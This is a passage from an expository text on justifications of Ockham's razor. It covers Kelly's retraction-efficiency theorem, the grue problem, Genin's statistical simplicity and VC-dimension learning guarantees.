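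Counting retractions gives a new reason to expect emeralds to stay green. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some date and blue from then on, with a different "grue" for each date. People who project green retract at most once, when they see a blue emerald. People who project grue with 2050 as the date may have to retract twice. If emeralds are still green after 2050, these people must eventually switch to "all green", and then a blue emerald may turn up. People who speak in terms of grue and bleen would describe the retractions differently but count the same number. The argument also doesn't dismiss the grue hypotheses as unnatural, since the method has to find the truth if one of them is true.

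The result depends on which worlds are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions of the riddle in which the same analysis favours projecting grue. We can construct one by using 2050 as the date in the definitions of grue and bleen, and supposing that either all emeralds are grue, or they are grue up to some date and bleen from then on. If they switch in 2050, all emeralds are green. A green emerald in 2050 would then prove that all emeralds are green, while no finite set of emeralds could prove that all are grue. So "all grue" is the simplest answer in this version, and anyone who projects green risks the extra retraction.

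Admitting every sequence with finitely many changes of colour and asking which one is true doesn't help either. Swapping the two colours from 2050 onwards leaves this problem unchanged but exchanges "all green" with "all grue", so no definition based only on the problem's structure can make one simpler than the other. Asking how many times the colour will change makes green the simplest answer again, but someone brought up on grue and bleen would ask how many times emeralds will change between those two, which makes grue the simplest.

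Kelly accepts that simplicity is relative to the question, because computer scientists also measure efficiency relative to a problem. This seems right, and it is better for simplicity to depend on a question than on an instrument's wiring, because people usually know what they want to find out. But the theory takes the question and the list of possible worlds as given, and in the emerald case these determine whether it favors green or grue.

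In particle physics, this definition of simplicity agrees with the choice scientists made. Particle physicists explain why certain reactions never happen by proposing conservation laws that forbid them. The philosopher and computer scientist Oliver Schulte asked which laws a method should conjecture to minimize retractions. The best method chooses laws that allow every reaction seen so far and forbid as many others as possible. On the available data, these laws make exactly the same predictions as the ones in physics textbooks, such as the conservation of charge and of baryon number. The simplest theory here has the most independent laws, whereas people who judge simplicity by counting principles would expect it to have the fewest. Each additional law forbids more reactions, so it leaves more for a future experiment to reveal.

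### The Ockham efficiency theorem

The theorem in Kelly's 2007 paper is about finding the full set of effects, given that this set is finite. A method follows Ockham's razor if every answer it gives, other than "?", is the simplest one compatible with the data, which here is $S_e$. It is stalwart if, having given the simplest answer, it keeps that answer as long as it remains the simplest. A method with both properties may still answer "?" for a long time before committing to a set.

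Kelly compares methods in each world by three things: how many times a method gives a false answer, how many times it retracts an answer, and when those retractions happen. He avoids deciding how many errors are as bad as one retraction. One method's record is at least as good as another's only if it has no more errors and each of its retractions can be paired, in order, with a different retraction in the other record that came at the same time or later.

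He then compares methods at a given moment, after data $e$. Answers already given can't be changed, so a method's rivals are the methods that solve the problem and have given the same answers so far. Kelly sorts worlds into levels, where level $n$ contains all worlds with exactly $n$ effects still to come, and takes each method's worst-case costs at each level, which may be infinite. A method is efficient if its worst case is at least as good as every rival's at every level. It is strongly beaten if some rival has a strictly better worst case at every level that contains any worlds.

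The theorem states that for any method that solves the problem, and any data $e$, these three conditions are equivalent:

- From $e$ onwards, the method follows Ockham's razor and is stalwart.
- From $e$ onwards, the method is efficient.
- From $e$ onwards, the method is never strongly beaten.

So a method is efficient if and only if it follows both rules, and a method that breaks either one is strongly beaten at some point.

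The proof generalizes the story of the hasty physicist. The opponent holds back further effects until the method gives the current set as its answer. The method must eventually give this answer, because there may be no more effects. The opponent then reveals one more effect, waits for the method to give the enlarged set as its answer, and repeats. At level $n$ this forces any method that solves the problem to retract at least $n$ times. The opponent can also wait as long as it likes between effects, so from level 1 upwards there is no limit on the errors or on how late the retractions come. A method that follows both rules retracts only when a new effect appears, so at level $n$ it retracts at most $n$ times (plus once immediately, if the latest data have just refuted its answer), and no other method can guarantee fewer retractions.

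Now suppose that a physicist has seen two particles and answers "three". The opponent sends nothing until the physicist goes back to "two", and then proceeds as before, which adds one retraction at every level. This happens even at the level where "three" is true, because in some worlds with exactly three particles the third arrives only after the physicist has given up on it, and the worst case is one of those worlds. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, ask how choosing a complex theory can be a mistake if the theory is true, which they consider the awkward question for any defence of the razor. They answer that the physicist has needlessly gone from "three" to "two" and back. Anyone who breaks the other rule, by dropping the simplest answer while it is still the simplest, also makes an unnecessary retraction.

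Counting retractions without their times would give a physicist who has violated the razor no reason to return to it. A physicist who has been saying "three" for a month will have to retract it in the worst case anyway, so going back to "two" today doesn't reduce the number of retractions, but it does make this one come sooner. When times are included, returning to the razor is better than continuing to violate it, however often the physicist has violated it before.

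The same paper extends the theorem to more general questions, where several sets of effects may share one answer, but the extension needs further assumptions about how those sets are nested. It also shows that choosing answers by coin toss brings no advantage. When two answers are equally simple, the razor requires waiting. Kelly imagines a machine that emits two kinds of particle. A physicist can hear the next particle rattling inside but can't yet see which kind it is. Guessing risks a retraction that waiting would avoid.

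### Worst cases instead of a prior

This argument does not assume that worlds with few effects are more probable than worlds with many. Someone who violates the razor has a worse worst case at every level, so we don't need to decide how likely each level is. The argument applies equally to a physicist who suspects that there are hundreds of particles. But if the physicist knows that there are at least ten, worlds with fewer are ruled out, and the simplest answer at the start is ten.

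Kelly acknowledges that the razor doesn't do at least as well as its rivals in every world, because a rival can avoid a retraction by a lucky guess. He also acknowledges that it doesn't have a better worst case than its rivals across all worlds, since that worst case is infinite for every method.

It can also do worse on average. Suppose the question is only whether any particle will ever appear. A hasty physicist says "yes" for 1,000 days, switches to "no" if nothing has appeared, and switches back to "yes" if a particle appears later. Suppose the probability is 0.6 that the first particle appears within the 1,000 days, 0.1 that it appears later, and 0.3 that it never appears. The hasty physicist retracts once if there is no particle and twice if it appears late, so the expected number of retractions is $0.3 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. A cautious physicist says "no" until a particle appears and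 retracts once if one does, so the expected number is 0.7. By Kelly's calculation, the cautious method has the lower average only if the probability of a particle within the 1,000 days is below one half.

So the argument avoids circularity because it doesn't average over worlds. This is reasonable for someone who has no defensible probabilities, which is the situation Kelly has in mind. It is less reasonable for a physicist who knows how such machines usually behave. If she has good evidence that particles tend to come early and wants to make few retractions, she should guess "yes".

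### Were the definitions made to fit?

The proof also needs Kelly's particular way of grouping worlds. In the earlier question about a single particle, suppose that at most one can ever appear. If we group the worlds by the day on which it appears, the hasty physicist does better in each of the first 1,000 groups and worse in all the others, so neither method beats the other. If there is no limit on the number of particles and we put all worlds in one group, every method has the same infinite worst case. The result holds when the groups are Kelly's levels, so one may suspect that he chose the levels to obtain it.

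Mayo-Wilson and Kelly defend the grouping by analogy with computer science. No useful sorting program has a longest possible running time over all lists, because lists can be arbitrarily long. Computer scientists therefore group lists by length and look for the worst case within each group. Nobody objects to this, since longer lists should take more time to sort. In the same way, more complex worlds should require more retractions.

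The analogy is good, except that we can measure the length of a list before we know anything about sorting, whereas Kelly's levels are more or less a count of the retractions that an opponent can still force. Once "simple" means "few forced retractions ahead", it isn't very surprising that starting with the simplest answer keeps retractions down. The theorem is more than a play on words because this notion of simplicity often agrees with judgements that scientists had already made for other reasons. It ranks lower-degree polynomials and causal diagrams with fewer arrows as simpler, and it picked out the accepted conservation laws. This agreement is some evidence that the definition captures part of what scientists mean by "simple".

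The choice of costs raises similar doubts. If Kelly counted only errors, violating the razor would make the worst case worse only at level 0, because at every other level the number of errors is unbounded for every method. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly reply that retractions are more sensitive than errors to the harm that violations do, though not more important. They also prove that the theorem still holds when errors are added to the other costs. That reply is fair, but the argument offers much less to someone who cares only about errors.

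They also admit that their definition of simplicity is very narrow. It can take account of knowledge about which effects may occur together, but not about their timing or order. If one effect always immediately follows another, the two should count as one, but the definition counts them as two. Shalizi, who prefers this approach to nearly all the others, writes in *Occam's Razor* that the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" are so far less than compelling, though he expects that someone can repair them. This seems likely for many problems because the proof idea is so robust, but a better definition would still have to start from a list of possible worlds.

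### Why retractions should matter

Many philosophers object that retractions are a merely practical matter. Changing one's mind is tiresome, and retracting a published paper is embarrassing, but neither seems to have much to do with whether a belief is justified. Kelly offers several replies, some better than others. He notes that scientists have good reason to disapprove of retractions, which are visible signs that something went wrong. Some people consider changes of mind a healthy sign of progress, but he answers that only unavoidable changes are healthy.

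He also has a proof by induction. Being able to verify a claim matters to knowledge, and verifying it means reaching the truth with at most one change of mind, from "no" to "yes". He infers that being one change of mind away from a state that matters must also matter, and so must being any number of changes away. This resembles the old argument that one grain of sand never makes the difference between a heap and no heap. Someone can accept the first step without accepting that every later step matters equally.

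A better reply starts from the idea, going back to Plato, that stable true beliefs are better than unstable ones. Suppose there are no more particles, and the cautious physicist says so. That belief is true, and nothing that happens will give the physicist a reason to drop it. Now suppose there is one more particle, and the hasty physicist has guessed as much. That belief is also true, but if the machine stays silent for long enough, the physicist will have to abandon it. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly argue that a true belief isn't knowledge if true information can dislodge it in this way. So a preference for few and early retractions concerns a person's relation to the truth, not just their comfort. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) goes further and bases its account of inductive reasons on the same idea, holding that people should believe something on the evidence only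 if doing so belongs to a method that minimizes changes of mind.

A means-ends justification depends more on whether people have the goal than on how the goal is labeled. Scientists who want the true theory, and who build further work on each theory they accept, have good reason to avoid needless changes of mind. The mango shopper has hardly any reason to avoid them, since changing a rule about softness does no harm.

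### What the chosen theory predicts

In *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick (2013) accepts that retraction efficiency is more than a practical convenience, but argues that it gives no reason to trust what the chosen theory predicts. People trust their lives to such predictions whenever they board an aircraft. The evidence for current aerodynamics fits a grue-like variant equally well, in which aircraft that pass today's safety checks start falling out of the sky tomorrow. According to Kelly, we prefer the standard theory because it is simpler. But his only justification for this preference is that people who adopt the variant may have to change their minds one more time than necessary on the way to the truth, which gives passengers no reason to expect a safe flight tomorrow.

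Salmon had made the same complaint about Karl Popper, who held that scientists test bold theories and keep the ones that survive, but never gain positive support for them. Salmon answered that a science without grounds for prediction would be dead. Kelly goes further than Popper by arguing that scientists should believe the theories they select, because those who believe only half-heartedly may take longer to settle on an answer, or never settle on one. Fitzpatrick replies that this gives them a reason to believe a theory as a way of reaching the truth efficiently in the long run, but that reason has no bearing on whether the theory will be right tomorrow.

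The theorem supports him, because it doesn't limit how long a method may answer "?". An engineer who suspends judgement about aerodynamics until 2100, and follows both rules from then on, is as efficient in Kelly's sense as one who accepts the standard theory today. The theorem rules out adopting the falling-aircraft theory now, but it doesn't require anyone to adopt the standard theory before the flight.

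Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. The first is that we should be content with efficiency, because nobody has ever given a non-circular reason to trust predictions about unobserved cases. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has, but doesn't think this makes efficiency a solution. The second is that Kelly could allow degrees of belief, as long as they help a method converge efficiently. Passengers could then be 99% confident in the standard theory. But they would hold that confidence because it helps the method converge in the long run, which gives them no reason to expect the aircraft to stay up.

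The first reply is better, provided that Kelly claims less. He has never claimed that the simplest theory is probably true, or even probably close to the truth. He writes that no argument could show this without circularity, since some effects may be too small for any present instrument to detect. The objection doesn't defeat his argument if we read it as advice on the order in which to try theories. The argument fails only as a complete account of why we rely on science, but Kelly invites that reading when he says that Ockham's razor does "the heavy lifting" in the choice of theories.

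Fitzpatrick suggests that simplicity may matter less here than Kelly thinks. If engineers' background knowledge already excludes theories on which aircraft suddenly fall, they can trust the remaining theory without appealing to Ockham's razor. Otherwise, passengers need an argument about the probability of error on the next case. The overfitting argument is at least about that probability, although Kelly set it aside as irrelevant to finding the true theory.

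## Convergence when the data are random

Kelly's efficiency theorem assumes that data can conclusively refute an answer. If a physicist has answered "two" and a third particle appears, the answer is false. Random data hardly ever refute an answer in this way. Even a fair coin has a $2^{-100}$ chance of landing heads 100 times in a row, so "fair" is still compatible with 100 heads in 100 tosses. Kelly's version of the razor allows only the simplest answer compatible with the data, so if "fair" is always compatible, nobody could ever call a coin biased. Elliott Sober objected that Kelly's approach may work when theories have deductive consequences for observations, but probably not when they only make observations more or less likely. Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, considers this worry well placed.

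Retractions also need a new definition. Two people who apply the same test to the same coin can get different answers after the same number of tosses, so the number of retractions depends on luck. The probability that the test gives a particular answer at a given sample size does not depend on luck, and a fall in that probability as the sample grows can count as a partial retraction.

### Physicists who answer at random

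Mayo-Wilson and Kelly introduced partial retractions for a different purpose, to deal with methods that choose their answers at random. In rock-paper-scissors, picking moves at random keeps an opponent from predicting them and reliably winning. A physicist who picked answers at random might also do better against an opponent who controls the particles.

They count retractions in two ways. Expected retractions are the average number of times a method drops an answer. Retractions in chance are the sum of all the falls in the probability of giving an answer:

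$$\hat\rho = \sum_{i}\sum_{T} \max\big(p_{i-1}(T) - p_i(T),\; 0\big),$$

where $p_i(T)$ is the probability that the method gives answer $T$ at stage $i$. If a physicist's probability of answering "none" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that is 0.3 of a retraction in chance.

The two counts can differ widely. Suppose a physicist tosses a coin every morning for 100 days to choose between answering "none" and "?". The probability of "none" is one half every day, so there are no retractions in chance, but the physicist drops "none" about 25 times on average. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly avoid this problem by judging a method at each moment in light of the answers it has already given. If the physicist answered "none" yesterday, the probability of that answer falls from 1 to one half before today's toss, and the fall is counted.

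Random answers bring no advantage on either count. The opponent waits until the method gives the current answer with probability 0.99, say, and then releases the next particle. The method must reach that probability because it converges to the truth, so $n$ particles force almost $n$ retractions in chance. The cautious physicist never makes more than $n$. Suppose that a physicist has seen two particles and answers "three" with probability 0.3. The opponent can wait until that probability has fallen nearly to zero, which brings the worst case to almost $n + 0.3$ retractions.

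Like the original theorem, this one requires finitely many effects that stay on record. The possible sets of effects must also allow any sequence of forced answers to be extended if a longer sequence exists. The problems of finding a polynomial law and finding a causal network both satisfy this condition.

The data in this theorem still aren't random, since a particle has either appeared or not. For random data, Mayo-Wilson and Kelly give only a sketch, which the coin can illustrate. After $n$ tosses, the method answers "fair" unless the share of heads differs from one half by more than $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$. This margin shrinks slowly enough for the method to settle on "fair" if the coin is fair, but it does shrink to zero, so the method eventually detects any bias. If the true probability of heads is 0.501, the margin after a million tosses is about 0.0037, and the method almost certainly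 answers "fair". After 100 million tosses the margin is about 0.0004, and the method almost certainly answers "biased". The chance that it answers "fair" has dropped by nearly one, which counts as nearly one full retraction. A small enough bias will force such a drop on any method that converges. A method that starts with "biased" can be forced to switch to "fair" and then back, for a total of nearly two retractions.

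Expected retractions work badly here because, at around 17 million tosses, the method is about equally likely to give either answer for this coin and may switch many times. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly therefore prefer retractions in chance for statistical questions. But they had not proved that methods favouring simple hypotheses come close to the minimum, or that other methods don't. They expected the second proof to be hard because bad luck sometimes makes every statistical method give an overly complex answer, so such methods can follow the razor only approximately.

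### Genin's statistical razor

In a dissertation written under Kelly, Genin replaces refutation with a standard that statistical tests can meet. A hypothesis is statistically verifiable if, for every $\alpha > 0$, there is a method that falsely affirms it with probability at most $\alpha$ at every sample size and, if it is true, affirms it with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. "The coin is biased" is verifiable in this sense, but "the coin is fair" isn't, because for any given number of tosses, a small enough bias makes practically no difference to the results.

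Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, connect this definition to topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness without necessarily measuring distance. In topology, a set is open if everything sufficiently near each member also belongs to the set. Genin and Kelly find the one topology on probability distributions whose open sets are exactly the verifiable hypotheses. The biased coins form an open set because any coin close enough to a biased one, even one with a bias of 0.501, is also biased. The set containing only the fair coin isn't open, since there are biased coins as near to it as we like.

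This gives a definition of simplicity for statistical hypotheses. A is simpler than a rival B if A contains a distribution that members of B approximate arbitrarily well. If that distribution is the true one, no amount of data will rule out B. "Fair" is simpler than "biased" because a bias can be arbitrarily small. Genin proves that, under this definition, a linear equation is also simpler than one that adds predictors to it, and a linear causal model is simpler than one that adds arrows to it.

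Genin stresses that none of this depends on a language or a prior. It does depend on which distributions are possible and on the assumption that the data are i.i.d. That assumption settles the emerald case before the theory can compare any hypotheses. If the colours of emeralds are independent draws from one distribution, emeralds can't all be green until some date and blue afterwards. But someone who records emeralds as grue or bleen, and assumes those records are i.i.d., rules out "all green" in the same way.

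Genin also proposes a new goal, that a larger sample should make a method more likely to reach the true answer. Ordinary tests don't always achieve this. Suppose a researcher says that a coin favours heads only if a fair coin would give at least as many heads as observed no more than 5% of the time. If the true probability of heads is 0.9, the researcher has a 59% chance of reaching the right answer after five tosses, 53% after six, 48% after seven and 81% after eight. The chance falls at first because every toss has to be heads, then rises at eight tosses because the test allows one tail. In a drug trial, the same problem could make a larger replication of a correct study less likely to succeed than the original.

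A method's probability of giving the true answer usually cannot rise steadily as the sample grows, so Genin allows limited drops. A method is $\alpha$-progressive if it converges to the truth and its probability of giving the true answer never falls by more than $\alpha$ as the sample grows. Under some technical conditions, such methods exist for every $\alpha > 0$ if the possible answers can be listed so that no answer is simpler than one listed before it. Genin proves that, at every sample size, an $\alpha$-progressive method has at most probability $\alpha$ of giving an answer more complex than the truth.

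For the proof, suppose a method has a 30% probability of calling a fair coin "biased" after 100 tosses. Because the method converges, this probability must eventually drop, say to 1% after 10,000 tosses. Now take a coin whose probability of heads is 0.500001. Over 10,000 tosses it behaves almost exactly like a fair coin, so the method calls it "biased" with nearly the same probabilities, 30% and then 1%. But "biased" is the true answer for this coin, so the method's probability of being right has fallen by about 29 percentage points. To limit such falls to 5 points, a method must therefore keep its probability of calling a fair coin "biased" at or below 5%.

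This is a means-ends justification because it doesn't assume that fair coins are common. It also applies at every sample size, not only in the long run. In practice, though, it leads to something close to what statisticians already do, which is to treat the simple hypothesis as the default and limit the probability of wrongly rejecting it. A method can also easily meet the requirement without learning anything for a long time. If it answers "?" for the first billion tosses, its probability of giving the true answer stays at zero throughout and so can't fall.

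Fitzpatrick's complaint about the aircraft passengers therefore still stands, and Genin largely accepts it. Genin replies that the analysis justifies methods but can't show whether the theories they select are true or will predict well. Genin adds that predicting the next case is a different question from choosing a theory and may need a different method. That seems right, but it doesn't give the passengers an argument about prediction.

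### The strongest guarantee a question allows

Genin holds that a method is justified if it finds the truth as well as any method could, given the difficulty of the question. In 2024 the philosopher Hanti Lin, who has written with Kelly and Genin, defended a similar principle, on which we should rank the kinds of convergence from weak to strong and require the strongest kind that the problem allows.

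Coins illustrate how much this can vary. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, classify several questions about the probability $p$ of heads, including these:

| The two possible answers | Strongest attainable guarantee |
|---|---|
| $p$ is below 0.4, or above 0.6 | A sample size fixed in advance limits both kinds of error |
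| $p$ is at most 0.5, or above 0.5 | A limit on wrongly answering "above 0.5", and eventual success otherwise |
| $p$ is a fraction, or a fraction plus $\sqrt 2$ | Eventual success only |
| $p$ is a fraction, or any other number | None; no method succeeds eventually in every case |

For the question in the top row, 150 tosses are enough for someone who goes by the majority to be wrong at most 5% of the time, whichever coin it is. If $p$ can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, no number of tosses guarantees that error rate. After a million tosses of a coin with $p = 0.500001$, the majority is still little better than a guess.

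Like Lu's learner, the method for the third question uses a numbered list, in this case of all the candidate values of $p$. In effect, it picks the first value within a shrinking margin of the observed share of heads. Any numbering works here too, even one that puts the simplest fractions last.

Even getting the right answer eventually can require an assumption about the world. Many methods for inferring causes from data have to decide whether two quantities are independent once a third is known. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the third quantity varies continuously and all distributions are possible, no test based on measurements of finite precision eventually gets this right in every case. Such a test does exist if the distribution of one of the two quantities can't change too abruptly as the third varies. This assumes smoothness, but they also prove that the assumption can be tested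 with data.

### Learners that converge without learning much

In machine learning, a learner is universally consistent if, for every distribution $D$, its true risk approaches the lowest risk that any rule could achieve on $D$. In some settings, a learner can achieve this just by memorizing the data it has seen.

Suppose each mango carries its grower's number, there is no limit to how high the numbers go, and each grower's mangoes are either all good or all bad. A learner known as Memorize stores the label of every grower the shopper has tried and answers 0, for "bad", for all others. It can be wrong only about an untried grower. If $p_k$ is the probability that a mango comes from grower $k$, the probability of meeting an untried grower after $m$ mangoes is

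$$\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^m.$$

This goes to zero whatever the values of $p_k$. Some finite group of growers supplies 99.9% of the mangoes, and the shopper will eventually try them all. The same holds for any other percentage below 100, so Memorize is universally consistent here. Yet it never uses data about one grower to predict the quality of another's mangoes. It would be just as consistent if it answered "good" for all untried growers, or only for the even-numbered ones. Consistency therefore gives no reason to treat unfamiliar cases one way rather than another.

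Convergence can also be extremely slow. Suppose all growers are good, and a mango comes from a grower numbered above $k$ with probability $1/(1+\log_2(k+1))$. Growers numbered above $m$ are each so rare that a shopper who has eaten $m$ mangoes has tried mangoes from hardly any of them. Memorize is therefore still wrong about at least 9% of mangoes after a thousand, nearly 5% after a million and 2.4% after a trillion. Giving high-numbered growers a larger share of the market can make convergence arbitrarily slow.

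Nearest-neighbour rules do generalize. They label a new mango by a majority vote among the $k$ tasted mangoes closest to it in softness. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such rules are universally consistent if $k$ grows without limit as the sample grows, but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the sample. The growing number of votes averages out noise, and the shrinking fraction lets the voters get closer to the new mango in softness. The proof assumes that the data are i.i.d., but not that the best classification is simple.

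But the voters may take a very long time to get close enough. If the softness scale is divided into a million equal stripes, each entirely good or entirely bad, and all degrees of softness are equally likely, then at least 999,000 stripes are untested after 1,000 mangoes. So by the averaging argument behind the textbook no-free-lunch theorem, each learner has an expected risk of at least 0.4995 on some labeling of the stripes. A larger sample doesn't remove the problem, because the scale could always have more stripes.

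This no-free-lunch result is compatible with consistency because of the order of the quantifiers. Let $h_S$ be the hypothesis that the learner chooses from a sample $S$ of $m$ cases, and let $L^*$ be the lowest risk that any rule could achieve on $D$. Consistency means that

$$\forall \varepsilon, \delta > 0 \;\; \forall D \;\; \exists m_0 \;\; \forall m \ge m_0: \quad P\,[L_D(h_S) \le L^* + \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

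The necessary sample size $m_0$ comes after $D$, so it can depend on the distribution, which the shopper doesn't know. A guarantee that the shopper could use would have the two the other way round:

$$\forall \varepsilon, \delta > 0 \;\; \exists m_0 \;\; \forall D \;\; \forall m \ge m_0: \quad P\,[L_D(h_S) \le L^* + \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Now a single $m_0$ works for every distribution, and the shopper can calculate it before buying any fruit. Consistency does not imply this guarantee, because it allows the required sample size to depend on the distribution. The stripes example shows that no learner can offer the guarantee when $L^*$ is the best risk of any rule. Sterkenburg also uses one sample size for all distributions, but compares the learner only with the best hypothesis in a class of limited capacity.

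Convergence alone therefore guarantees almost nothing for a learner that has to act on a finite sample. Genin's theorem does constrain a method's early answers, but only for people who want to avoid losing a true answer as the data grow, which may not be what matters when they have to act. Suppose the question is whether a drug ever damages the liver, and none of the first 50 patients has been harmed. "Never" is the simplest answer in Genin's sense. But a drug that harms one patient in 20 would harm none of the first 50 about 8% of the time, and a doctor needs to know that when deciding whether to prescribe it.

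## Limiting the capacity of the hypothesis class

One sample size can be large enough for every distribution if the learner only has to come close to the best hypothesis in a class of limited capacity. The main argument for simplicity in machine learning rests on this guarantee. The guarantee is about the probability of a mistake on the next case, which the passengers and the doctor care about, and it doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

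### Shattering and the VC dimension

A hypothesis class shatters a set of cases if, for every possible labeling of those cases, it contains a hypothesis that produces that labeling. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

Rules of the form "good if softer than $t$" have VC dimension 1. Depending on $t$, such a rule can classify any single mango as good or bad, but it can't classify one mango as good and a softer one as bad. Bands have VC dimension 2, because no band can include two mangoes and leave out a third whose softness lies between them.

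If the shopper scores redness as well as softness, each mango is a point on a chart. A half-plane rule draws a straight line across the chart and calls everything on one side good. If three mangoes don't lie on one line, a rule can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side, which covers all eight labelings. With any four mangoes, there is some labeling that no half-plane rule can produce. If three of them lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from the outer two. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Half-planes therefore have VC dimension 3.

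The rule "good if $\sin(\alpha x)$ is positive" has only one adjustable parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite. It can produce any labeling of any number of mangoes with softness 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. To find the $\alpha$ for a given labeling, we start with 1, add 10 if the mango at 0.1 should be bad, add 100 if the one at 0.01 should be bad, and so on, and multiply the total by $\pi$. For example, labeling the first three good, bad and good gives $\alpha = 101\pi$. The three sines are then $\sin 10.1\pi$, $\sin 1.01\pi$ and $\sin 0.101\pi$, which are positive, negative and positive.

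The VC dimension depends only on which labelings a class can produce, so it doesn't matter how we write the hypotheses down. Thresholds have dimension 1 whether we measure softness or its logarithm. Sterkenburg considers this a big advantage over description length. The philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out that treating every pair of observations as a single observation makes the VC dimension smaller. Sterkenburg replies that it makes the sample smaller too.

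The class containing "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are blue" has VC dimension 1, and so does the class containing "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are bleen". Since capacity is the same in both languages, we can't use it to choose between the two classes.

Capacity also does not measure the simplicity of a single hypothesis. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a theorem, under the title "Occam's razor", showing that learners that find short descriptions of the data predict well. The theorem holds because there are few short descriptions. Judea Pearl had already noted in 1978, about similar results, that any other set with equally few hypotheses would do just as well. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later derived a parallel guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small classes of hypotheses with long descriptions. Vapnik, who took Occam's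 razor to mean having few parameters, thought that learning theory should perhaps discard it.

### Uniform convergence

For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the law of large numbers ensures that the empirical error approaches the true risk as the sample grows. But a learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, and the one that fits best may do so only by chance. If 1,000 people each label ten mangoes by tossing coins, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, even though that person would still have only a 50% chance of labeling the next mango correctly.

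To prevent this, the empirical errors of all the hypotheses in the class have to be close to their true risks at the same time. A class $H$ has the uniform convergence property if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size from which on, for every distribution $D$,

$$P\,\big[\,|L_D(h) - L_S(h)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } h \in H\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

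The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, which goes back to a 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, states that a class has this property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. It also gives the size of the margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all empirical errors are within

$$\varepsilon_H(m,\delta) = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

of the true risks, where $m$ is the sample size and $c$ is a constant. The examples below set $c$ to 1. The constants in actual proofs are larger, so real guarantees are looser than these numbers suggest, but ratios between them stay the same.

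A finite VC dimension helps because it makes a good fit hard to get by luck. A hundred mangoes have about $10^{30}$ possible labelings, and half-planes can produce at most 9,902 of them. If the labels were coin flips, there would be practically no chance that any line fits all hundred. A class of infinite VC dimension can fit anything, so its good fit is no evidence. The textbook no-free-lunch theorem supplies this half of the proof. Such a class shatters sets much larger than any given sample. On the unseen part of such a set, every learner does badly for some labeling, even though the class contains a hypothesis that labels every point correctly.

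Uniform convergence gives a guarantee for empirical risk minimization in three short steps. Let $\hat h$ be the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample, and $h^*$ the one in $H$ with the lowest true risk. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(\hat h) \;\le\; L_S(\hat h) + \varepsilon_H \;\le\; L_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_H \;\le\; L_D(h^*) + 2\varepsilon_H.$$

The outer steps apply uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because $\hat h$ fits the sample at least as well as $h^*$ does. Suppose the margin is three percentage points and the best line misclassifies 10% of all mangoes. It then misclassifies at most 13% of the sample, and so does the line that the learner picks. The learner's line therefore misclassifies at most 16% of new mangoes. The earlier bound for finite classes gave a similar result, but this one also covers the infinitely many lines on a chart.

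Sterkenburg distinguishes two guarantees. The reliability guarantee, given by the whole chain of inequalities, is that the chosen hypothesis is close to the best in the class. The "what you see is what you get" guarantee, given by the first inequality and its mirror image, is that the training error is a good indication of the true risk. So if even the best-fitting line misclassifies 40% of the sample, the shopper learns that lines are no good for this problem.

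Both guarantees apply before the sample is drawn. They limit how often the procedure goes wrong, but they give no probability that this particular line, chosen from this particular sample, has a low risk. Concluding that it does requires a further argument. A follower of the statistician Ronald Fisher would argue that either the training error is close to the true risk or something very improbable has happened. A follower of Jerzy Neyman would argue that people who always act on such bounds will seldom go wrong in the long run. Sterkenburg accepts that guarantees of this kind can justify a method, and the rest of the argument depends on this.

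### The core argument

Sterkenburg's core argument turns the fundamental theorem into advice. In its later formulation it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To have the reliability guarantee and the "what you see is what you get" guarantee, one must keep the hypothesis class simple.
2. One should aim to have these guarantees.
3. So one should aim to keep the hypothesis class simple.

"Simple" here means having a low VC dimension. The fundamental theorem proves the first premise. The argument does not require the truth to be simple, and because the margin grows with the VC dimension, it also supports preferring the simpler of two classes with finite VC dimension.

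The advice becomes absurd, however, when taken to its extreme. The simplest possible class contains a single hypothesis and has VC dimension 0. A learner with only one option always picks the best one available, so the guarantee is excellent, but the learner has nothing to learn.

The trouble is that a learner's true risk has two parts, and the argument concerns only one of them:

$$L_D(\hat h) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} L_D(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_D(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} L_D(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

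A small class keeps the estimation error low and so prevents overfitting. But shrinking the class can raise the approximation error, which is the risk of the best hypothesis in the class, and can never lower it. Suppose all degrees of softness are equally common and mangoes are good exactly when their softness is between 0.45 and 0.9. The best threshold is then wrong about the overripe mangoes, which are 10% of the total, while the best band is never wrong. With 10,000 mangoes, the estimation error is guaranteed to be at most 4.0 percentage points for thresholds and 4.5 for bands. The shopper's total risk is therefore at most 14% with thresholds and 4.5% with bands.

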